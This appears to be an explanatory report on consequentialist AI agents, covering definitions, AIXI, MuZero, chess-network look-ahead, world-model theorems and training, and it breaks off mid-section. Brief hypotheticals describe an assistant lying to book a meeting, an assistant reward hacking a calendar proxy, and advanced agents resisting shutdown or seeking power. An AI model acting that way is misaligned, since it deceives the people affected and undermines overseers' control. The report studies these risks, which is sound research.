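# Consequentialist AI agents: whether they can be built and how much of AI risk research they deserve

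## What a consequentialist agent is, and which judgements have to be made

A consequentialist AI agent chooses its actions by the effects it expects them to have on the world. The term is unrelated to consequentialism as an ethical theory, and such an agent can have any goal. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are about these agents rather than AI in general. Anyone deciding where risk research should go therefore has to judge whether such agents can exist, whether current work is heading towards them, and how much of the danger they account for.

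Suppose a manager asks a software assistant to book a meeting with a busy client. Its developers might have trained it to imitate thousands of records of secretaries booking meetings. It sends a polite email with a few possible times, waits two days and sends a reminder, because that is what the secretaries did. Another kind of assistant predicts what each available step would lead to and takes the one most likely to end in a booked meeting. Most days the two would probably send the same email, but they differ when the client doesn't answer. The first assistant can do little beyond sending its reminder. The second may consider phoning the client's deputy, or sending an email that falsely says the client's boss is coming. If the false email is more likely to work, and nothing in the objective counts against lying, the assistant will send it.

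The contrast is not clear-cut. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists imitation as one way to avoid consequentialist reasoning, but adds that a system imitating a human who reasons about consequences must represent that reasoning somewhere inside itself. This would apply to a system that imitates a secretary, since secretaries plan.

### Objective, process and behaviour

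People call at least three different things "consequentialist". An *objective* is consequentialist when it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them, for example by checking only whether a meeting is in the diary. A *process* is consequentialist when the system internally predicts what its options would lead to and compares the results. *Behaviour* is consequentialist when it looks as if it came from such a comparison, whether or not it did. It is an easy mistake to infer one from another, for example to conclude that a system plans because it was trained on outcomes.

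*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict existing text. The model is scored on how much probability it gave to the word that came next, not on how the text affects a reader. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system acts and is scored, and training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. RL can reward an outcome, such as winning a game, or an action, such as writing a polite email, so it does not necessarily involve a consequentialist objective.

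Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want. For example, they want an assistant to book meetings that both people find useful, but they reward it when a calendar invitation is accepted. The accepted invitation is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. An assistant with access to the client's calendar could accept the invitation on the client's behalf and collect the reward even if nobody plans to meet. That is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. A *world model* is a system's internal means of predicting the consequences of its actions. A chess program can get one from the rules of the game, but an assistant that plans ahead to book meetings needs one that can predict how people will behave.

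A thermostat is about the simplest device to which anyone seriously attributes a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a thermostat can be described about equally simply as reacting ("if the room is too cold, start heating") or as pursuing a goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). Its behaviour therefore only just counts as goal-directed, and it has essentially no consequentialist process inside it, since it predicts nothing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends studying such cases anyway, arguing that a theory of agency should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

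Changing what the device's actions do can expose the missing process. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat alone therefore fails the definition, while the thermostat together with its design process passes. They say the same of most systems produced by RL, because the policy is frozen once training stops and the goal-directedness belongs to the training process. But frozen weights don't settle the question for a language model, which can still change course when its prompt mentions that a tool has stopped working.

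Arbital gives a good example of a system with a consequentialist objective but no consequentialist process. An RL system that learns to play the video game Pong may repeat what won before without modelling what happens when the paddle moves. As long as the game stays the same, an observer couldn't tell it apart from a system that does model the effects of its moves.

Researchers can use chess engines to distinguish the senses of "consequentialist" quantitatively. Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's policy output suggests which moves to explore, and its value output predicts how the game will end. The search visits a move more often when the policy favours it or its predicted result is better, and the engine plays the most visited move. The network learns from games the engine plays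 against itself. Its value output is trained on the final result and its policy output on the search's visit counts. With the search running, Leela is consequentialist in process and behaviour, and its training ultimately depends on game results.

Leela still plays well without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament in which Leela scored an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 2858 with 400 search simulations per move and 2292 with its policy network alone. They also trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict how the engine Stockfish would rate each move, using 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated. This network reached 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It was trained on the accuracy of its predictions, not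 on whether it won. Though it does no explicit search, it still compares outcomes one step ahead, because it predicts the chance of winning for every legal move and plays the move with the highest.

Evidence suggests that the bare policy network looks further ahead than that. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a small model that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was 92% accurate in positions where Leela finds a single best line. They also showed that the network's choice of move depends on these internal representations of future moves. A network could represent a future move without weighing one future against another, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that this one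 considers several lines of play and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. This looks much more like a process that compares outcomes, which the network learned without a designer programming it in.

In the reverse case, a network computes a good move but doesn't play it, so judging it only by its moves would underrate what it computes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, and in 97.0% of them Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. The late layers favour safe play,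 whereas the winning moves were mostly sacrifices and checks. Pushing the network's activity away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

Language models are harder to classify. Ruoss and colleagues' comparison includes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained to predict text and then tuned to follow instructions. It had a chess rating of about 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Predicting the next move in a game record is not a consequentialist objective, because the likely move counts as correct whether or not it wins. Yet the model's play looks like an attempt to win, and we can't tell from its score how it chooses moves.

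A more sceptical view is that no amount of evidence will settle such questions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavioural nor mechanistic tests can objectively measure goal-directedness (the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour). Formal measures exist, such as the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), but on this view their scores only reflect how well some formal model fits the system. This would do limited damage to risk research, because a prediction that an assistant will find a way round a blocked step can be tested whatever one calls the assistant.

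### How the class became central, and two definitions

The modern argument starts with Omohundro (2008). In *The Basic AI Drives*, he claimed that a robot built only to play chess would, without careful design, resist being turned off because it could not win games while off. He argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

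A decade later, a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), took Omohundro to be describing AI that already exists and called the idea a fantasy. The complaint is fair for existing chess programs, which model only the board and so have no representation of an off switch. But Omohundro's claim was about advanced systems, which can plan across a broader range of things. Arbital describes a chain that a broad planner could follow: a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car fetches milk. A program that can follow that chain has reasons to take account of things off the board.

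Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) put the argument in its best-known form. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant agent could have a trivial or harmful goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a superintelligence in his sense is a consequentialist reasoner by definition. The definition does not address whether a very capable AI of some other kind is possible.

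By 2020 neural networks dominated AI, and that question had become hard to avoid. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, answered it that year with a list of traits that together make a system goal-directed:

- self-awareness: it models itself as part of the world, with effects on it;
- planning: it considers many possible courses of action, long ones included;
- consequentialism: it picks among them by the value of their outcomes;
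- scale: distant and long-delayed effects make a difference to its choice;
- coherence: its parts work towards the one plan it has judged best;
- flexibility: it revises the plan when circumstances change.

Ngo offered the list as a starting point, and each trait comes in degrees. "Consequentialism" is one of the traits and corresponds to the process described above. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism and almost none of the other traits. Kenton and colleagues note that Ngo's traits describe agency in a much stronger sense than their own definition requires. Risk arguments need the stronger sense, because nobody expects a navigator to resist shutdown.

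Many later risk analyses start from the definition of an APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) system in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). An APS system meets three conditions. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving its objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

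Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if what it does is close enough to planning that treating it as a planner gives the right predictions. It doesn't need an explicit objective function or to maximise expected utility, so he asks less of the internal process than critics sometimes assume. By this test, AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, are planners, but a thermostat isn't. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith leaves open how to classify systems like GPT-3. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt called for one doesn't qualify as a planner, since it didn't produce the plan in order to bring anything about.

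The main difference between the two definitions is that Carlsmith makes capability a condition, while Ngo keeps it separate from goal-directedness. An incompetent schemer could therefore score high on Ngo's traits but fail Carlsmith's test. Carlsmith's definition is more useful for deciding what could cause a catastrophe, but Ngo's is probably better for noticing that a system is heading that way, because it allows for partial cases.

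### What has to be decided

In this report, calling consequentialist agents a "research priority" means that researchers should study their safety. The phrase can also mean that researchers should try to build them, and the two meanings can conflict: someone may want much more safety research on these agents because they think nobody should build them yet. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give two reasons to build agents. They say that agency is a core part of how AI becomes more intelligent, because a system that acts gets feedback from the results, and that an agent can work out the steps to a goal when its user can't specify them all in advance. They also cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. Their notion of agency is broad enough to include a robotic vacuum cleaner, however, so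 the survey is weak evidence about consequentialist agents in particular.

Whoever allocates that research has to make three judgements. One is whether consequentialist agents capable enough to matter can be built. This includes whether they are possible in principle and whether companies' current training leads to them. Evidence about objectives alone is not enough to make this judgement.

Another judgement is whether consequentialist agents deserve priority whatever the timeline, the forecast of when AI will reach a given capability. Carlsmith says his main arguments don't depend on when the systems arrive, though he grants that the date affects how much we can learn about future systems from today's. He also sets aside which interventions are available and how they compare with work on other problems. So a reader who accepts his whole case for the danger still has to estimate the *marginal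 value* of the research, the good that the next researcher or grant would do.

The last judgement is whether risk analysis should concentrate on this class. Carlsmith thinks that power-seeking, acting to gain or keep the ability to influence outcomes, is the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. An AI system that doesn't seek power may do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. He says explicitly that this is one of several worries about AI. Someone could accept every step of his argument and still fund other work, if they thought that people using obedient systems for bad ends were a more likely source of disaster.

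## Judging whether such a system can be built in principle

Four kinds of evidence could show that a consequentialist agent is possible. The weakest is a mathematical definition of what such an agent would do, which shows that the idea is coherent but may describe behavior no machine can compute. A computable approximation is stronger evidence, because a computer could run it given enough time. A working system in a narrow domain, such as a board game, is stronger still. The strongest evidence would be a working system that pursues goals across most of the things people do.

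Researchers have defined consequentialist agents, developed several approximations and built many narrow systems. They have not agreed that anyone has built a general consequentialist agent, though evolution produced one in humans.

### AIXI, the mathematical definition

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the definition, AIXI, in 2000 and sets it out at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI deals with an unknown environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever sets the reward decides what the agent is for. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a one-line formula for its choice of action at time $t$. Split into two parts, with $n = t+m$ for the last step the agent considers, the formula is:

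$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} \left( \sum_{k=t}^{n} r_k \right) w_n$$

$$w_n = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:n}) = e_{1:n}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to start with the weight $w_n$ and then read the first line from right to left:

- $a$ stands for an action, $r$ for a reward, and $e$ for an observation together with its reward. The subscript $1{:}n$ means everything from step 1 to step $n$, and $m$ is how many steps ahead the agent looks.
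- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is one hypothesis about how the environment works.
- The weight $w_n$ adds up every program that would output exactly these observations and rewards if it received these actions. A program counts for $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight, so simple hypotheses count for most.
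- The large bracket holds the total reward along one possible future.
- Each $\sum$ to the left of the bracket averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ assumes that the agent will then take its best action.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action that starts the best plan.

Suppose AIXI considers only the next reward, and only two programs fit everything it has seen so far, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 89% likely. AIXI can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.89. The right button gives a reward of 10 if the longer program is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1.11. AIXI presses the right button because its expected reward is higher, even though AIXI assigns an 89% chance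 to getting nothing from it.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments when simpler environments count for more (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). A specialised agent can still beat it in a particular environment. AIXI also learns fast. Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's which implies that, if the rules of the environment take $K$ bits to write down, the squared errors in AIXI's predictions have an expected total of at most $K \ln 2$, however long it runs. For rules 1,000 bits long, that limit is about 693.

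But no computer can run AIXI. To weigh its hypotheses, the computer would have to know which of infinitely many programs output the agent's history. Some of those programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. He describes it as only limit-computable, which means a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but no one could tell when it had settled.

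### What the approximations achieved

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and lets each run for at most $t$ units of time per step. He shows that it does at least as well, by his measure of intelligence, as any other agent within those limits. Its running time, however, grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. A program of 1,000 bits is only as long as 125 characters of text, yet there are roughly $10^{301}$ bit strings of that length. Goertzel, in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), calls AIXI*tl* completely infeasible in practice. It still shows that, in principle, the incomputability goes away once the comparison is limited to agents of bounded size and speed.

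Veness and colleagues designed an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, to run on an ordinary computer. It replaces both parts of the formula that require heavy computation. It plans by sampling possible futures, sampling the promising ones more often, a method called Monte-Carlo tree search. With enough time, the estimates converge on the right values. To learn, it replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting can average over a huge number of these models with little computation.

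The agent learned to play small games from experience, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. Like AIXI, it explores without being told to, because it will take an action just to gather information when it expects that information to raise its later reward. But its models can only pick up patterns that show in recent experience, which leaves out most of what one would need to know to run a business. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, concede that nobody has yet derived practical, scalable algorithms from this theory. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't include instructions for building an engine.

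### The cost of planning and how to avoid it

Even an agent that knew exactly how its environment worked would have trouble planning. Suppose it has 10 possible actions at each step and wants to plan 100 steps ahead. There are $10^{100}$ sequences of actions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need $10^{91}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Planning takes even longer when the agent can't be sure what each action will lead to. According to Veness and colleagues, exact planning $m$ steps ahead takes time on the order of $|\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{X}|^m$ in the general case, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of things the agent might perceive in response. If every action can have 10 different results, there are $10^{200}$ possible futures to check.

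Planners avoid this problem by searching a few steps ahead and estimating the rest. Suppose the agent has learned to estimate how much reward it can expect from any situation onward. It can then look 5 steps ahead, which means $10^5$ sequences, and score each one by the reward along the way plus the estimate for the situation at the end. The same computer would finish in a ten-thousandth of a second. If the estimates were perfect, the agent would lose nothing by stopping at step 5, because they would already account for the rewards in the other 95 steps. Real estimates are imperfect, so much of the difficulty shifts from searching to learning good estimates. The value output of the chess engine Leela is such an estimate. Genewein and colleagues think such shortcuts explain most of the progress in search, since brute force fails in virtually every domain except toy ones.

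MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, uses this method without being given the rules of the game. It learns a model that predicts the reward from each action and what will follow, and it also learns to estimate value and identify promising moves. It then searches inside the learned model. In its board-game tests it ran 800 simulations per move, a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

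DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks ahead only during training. It learns a world model from experience, simulates sequences of about 15 steps inside that model, and uses them to improve its policy. A learned value estimate again accounts for rewards after the last simulated step. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. One was collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of preparatory steps, and it learned to do this without human examples. When it plays, it runs the trained policy without any search, so it works more like Leela's bare policy network than like MuZero.

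Both systems are strong evidence that narrow consequentialist systems can be built, and MuZero is about as clear an example of a consequentialist process as anyone has built. But both are far from general agents. Each learns a new game or task largely from scratch, in a simulator where it can fail repeatedly, with a reward that a program can compute. MuZero's model of Go, like AlphaGo's, covers only the game.

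### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI also stands outside its environment, a defect that more computing power wouldn't fix. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call such agents "dualistic" and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing that happens in the game can damage his brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't model all of it, and she is made of the same kind of stuff, so events in it can change her.

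Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four problems. *Decision theory* has to explain what it means for Emmy to consider an action she won't take, when her choice is a fact about the world. *Embedded world-models* have to represent a world that is bigger than they are and includes Emmy. *Robust delegation* is about how Emmy can improve herself, or build a successor, so that the result still pursues her goals. *Subsystem alignment* is about how she can stop her own parts from working towards other goals.

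All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the usual guarantees don't apply in such a world, because they assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses this fix and reports both positive and negative results. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about a recent extension of the theory that lets an agent reason about environments containing other agents like itself.

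None of this stops anyone from building an agent. People and robots are part of the world they act on, and they manage without a finished theory. The gap in theory matters more for predicting what a capable agent would do. Nothing in AIXI's environment can change its policy, whereas real software can be overwritten, so we can't directly infer from theorems about AIXI how a real agent would respond to the prospect of modification or shutdown.

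### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at enough different multi-step goals must have a model of the world. Some researchers have hoped to build capable agents without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

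The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the current state in full, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can be to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained into a sequence of $n$ sub-goals, where $n$ is the *depth*, or joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is rational in any other way or that it was trained by a particular method.

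The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices between alternatives. As an illustration, take a robot that can push a stiff door. Give it the goal "either the door opens on at least 60 of the next 100 pushes, or it opens on fewer", and have it signal by its first move which of the two it is going for. A competent robot will go for the likelier one. By changing the number 60 until the robot switches, one can work out roughly how likely the door is to open on any push. Questions like this about every state and action give an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

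$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the door opens half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 11 pins the probability down to within 0.24. At depth 101 the error is at most 0.075. Depth can make up for unreliability. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but at depth 1,001 the error is still at most 0.071. An agent that pursues very long goals with any success at all must therefore have a lot of accurate information about how its environment works. The exception is rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, then at depth 101 and $\delta = 0.1$ the error could be almost five times the probability itself, and the agent may know next to nothing about that event.

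Short-sighted agents are an exception, because they don't need to have learned their environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show this for the case where every goal has to be met immediately after the first action. They construct an agent that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour can't reveal anything about them. This gives designers some reason to be interested in agents with very short horizons.

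They also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's main condition. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The model they extracted was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the goal depth the agent could handle. So the result seems to hold even when agents fail at some goals, as one would expect real systems to do, at least in a tiny environment.

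The theorem establishes what a competent agent must contain, but it doesn't show that anyone can train one. If anything, it shows that doing so is hard, because Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it works in. They also stress that the theorem doesn't establish what the agent uses the model for. An impossibly large table that lists the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem, since anyone could extract the probabilities from it, yet it would compare no outcomes when it acts. Part of the trouble is the term "world model", which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes is still ambiguous, since even a plain policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly.

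The result also depends on restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the agent can always return to any state, which rules out irreversible events such as accidents and permanent shutdown. It also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, but this may matter less, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of it.

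### Human beings as an existence proof

People are the best evidence that a general consequentialist agent is possible. Someone who saves for thirty years to buy a house is choosing actions for their distant effects, and the same person can plan a wedding or a lawsuit. The brain that does this weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. So the laws of physics allow such an agent, and running one doesn't take an enormous amount of energy.

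People count as consequentialist agents even though much of what they do is habit and, as Richens and colleagues point out, they often handle new situations with quick heuristics or by analogy with familiar ones. An agent only has to select actions by their expected effects, and people do this often enough to build dams and win elections. Their use of shortcuts strengthens the case that such a system can be built, because it shows that an agent can be effective without anything like AIXI's exhaustive comparison.

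Another objection is that computers may be unable to do what brains do. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. Even if he is right, nobody has shown that planning depends on consciousness, and chess engines already plan well enough to beat every human player.

The weak point is the step from "exists" to "people can build it". The existence of human beings proves that a general consequentialist agent is possible, but leaves almost completely open how hard one is to build. Fusion has powered the Sun for billions of years, yet physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station for some seventy years. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animal life to work with, so the brain's low energy use is very little evidence of how much effort it takes to find a design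 that works as well.

They also show only that human-level agents are possible. The claim that machines could go further needs separate support. Genewein and colleagues point out that software can run faster on better hardware, and that anyone can copy it along with everything it has learned. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

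### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a program for it exists. They claim to prove that nobody could feasibly find such a program by machine learning. As they remind the reader, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, flying pigs are possible in principle too.

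In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia has far better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her program has to fit within some fixed size, and its responses have to be human-like slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 100 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, random guessing scores 10%, and she only has to do noticeably better than that. She also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

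The proof reduces a known hard problem to Dr. Ingenia's. In the known problem, someone draws examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it several times on the examples and test whether any of the resulting programs beat chance on fresh ones. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so she can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that the apparently human-like ones are "decoys".

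Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error in van Rooij and colleagues' proof to the source of its examples. They describe the task as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows the examples to come from any process that a computer can sample from efficiently. That includes processes that scramble their inputs with a cryptographic function, which are designed to be hard for any learner. Human behaviour has much more structure. A record of human chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no learner can learn some patterns, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

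He also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. Every step of the proof still holds if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. It would follow that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

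Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. Guerzhoy doubts this would work, because people need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the steps are left out, the problem is hard only because useful information has been hidden. He adds that any repaired proof would have to deal with *inductive bias*, the built-in assumptions that suit a learning method to some problems more than others. For example, image networks do well on photographs partly because their design builds in assumptions that fit the structure of photographs.

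Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the proof, though he says he hasn't proved the opposite. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable.

Even a correct proof would not have settled whether consequentialist agents are possible, because such an agent doesn't have to resemble a person. MuZero learned Go without copying human games, and a system can be dangerous at hacking without resembling a human hacker. Genewein and colleagues list several things that AI systems had done by 2026 using large amounts of computing power, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Those systems may well be "decoys" as models of the human mind,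 but they found real security flaws. Whether they are consequentialist agents depends on what their training produced.

### Whether general AI has to be an agent

Someone could accept that general AI is possible and still doubt that it will choose actions by their effects. Genewein and colleagues agree that, in theory, high ability can exist without agency. An "oracle", for example, would answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of its own. But they expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because keeping humans in the loop is slow and expensive. This prediction depends on incentives, which laws or liability could change.

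They also warn that oracles and agents are less distinct than they seem. A system that answers questions about a world it is part of also acts on that world through its text. If its objective is to make its future predictions come true, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable. For example, an oracle that forecasts share prices could improve its score by publishing forecasts that traders will act on. Careful design might or might not remove that incentive, and this question applies to non-agentic AI in general.

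Turning a good predictor into an agent also looks fairly easy. Genewein and colleagues cite recent theoretical work suggesting that the predictor could provide most of AIXI's capability, with planning added on top. If that holds for real systems, anyone with a very good oracle could ask it what each available action would lead to and take the action with the best predicted outcome. General AI therefore doesn't have to be a consequentialist agent, but the first organisation to build a general oracle will probably be able to build an agent soon afterwards.

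### From "impossible" to "safe", and from "possible" to "likely"

These results rule out an exact optimiser but not a dangerous approximation, though people often assume they rule out both. A perfect consequentialist agent is impossible because AIXI is incomputable and exact planning over long horizons is infeasible. But perfect chess is also beyond any foreseeable computer, and chess engines still beat people. Genewein and colleagues argue that an impossibility result has little practical relevance unless it also rules out good approximations, and that theorists know much less about when good approximations exist. They suspect that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. That makes it hard to prove in advance either that approximations will stay harmless or that they will become dangerous.

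The opposite mistake is to conclude that consequentialist agents are likely because they are possible. AIXI, MuZero and human beings should change the mind of anyone who thought such agents were incoherent or physically impossible. But people who already thought them possible should hardly change their estimate of when a general one will arrive, since Hutter's definition and the theorem of Richens and colleagues would hold even if nobody ever built one.

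## Judging whether current training leads to such systems

Companies train a frontier language model in stages. They first score it on how well it matches text that people wrote, and later score it increasingly on results. Rewarding results doesn't determine how a system gets them, so this training may not be moving steadily toward a consequentialist agent, even though it looks that way. Even researchers who accept this description of training disagree about what kind of system it produces.

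### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, the model receives a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Suppose the text is a secretary's email that proposes meeting on Tuesday. If the model gave "Tuesday" a probability of 25%, that word adds 1.39 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69. The loss is the same whether or not the client ever came to the meeting.

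Developers then train the model on sample conversations, where it still learns to match text, and after that on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and RL makes highly rated answers more likely. People judge an answer by how it strikes them, without waiting to see whether the advice works, so a persuasive wrong answer can get a higher rating than a clumsy right one. Some ratings come from AI systems that compare answers with written principles. These ratings can reward a way of acting, such as being honest, whatever its results.

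In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a test. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code. A correct answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of how the model reached it.

In long tasks, the model gets tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, and takes dozens or hundreds of steps before receiving a score. The score may depend on whether a piece of software works at the end. By then the model has changed files and run programs, so the reward depends on how its actions affect an environment, as it does for a system that plays a game.

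An assistant that schedules meetings could go through all of this training. Pretraining would reward it for matching secretaries' emails, and raters would reward an email that reads well. A test could check whether the proposed time is free in both diaries. A long task could run for two simulated weeks and reward the assistant only if the meeting takes place.

Developers have practical reasons to move towards training models on results. Nobody has a record of the right steps for most long tasks, and checking whether software works takes less work than judging 200 separate steps. Training a model to match human work also does little to help it outperform the people it copies.

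### Why rewarding results need not produce a planner

The simplest form of RL changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

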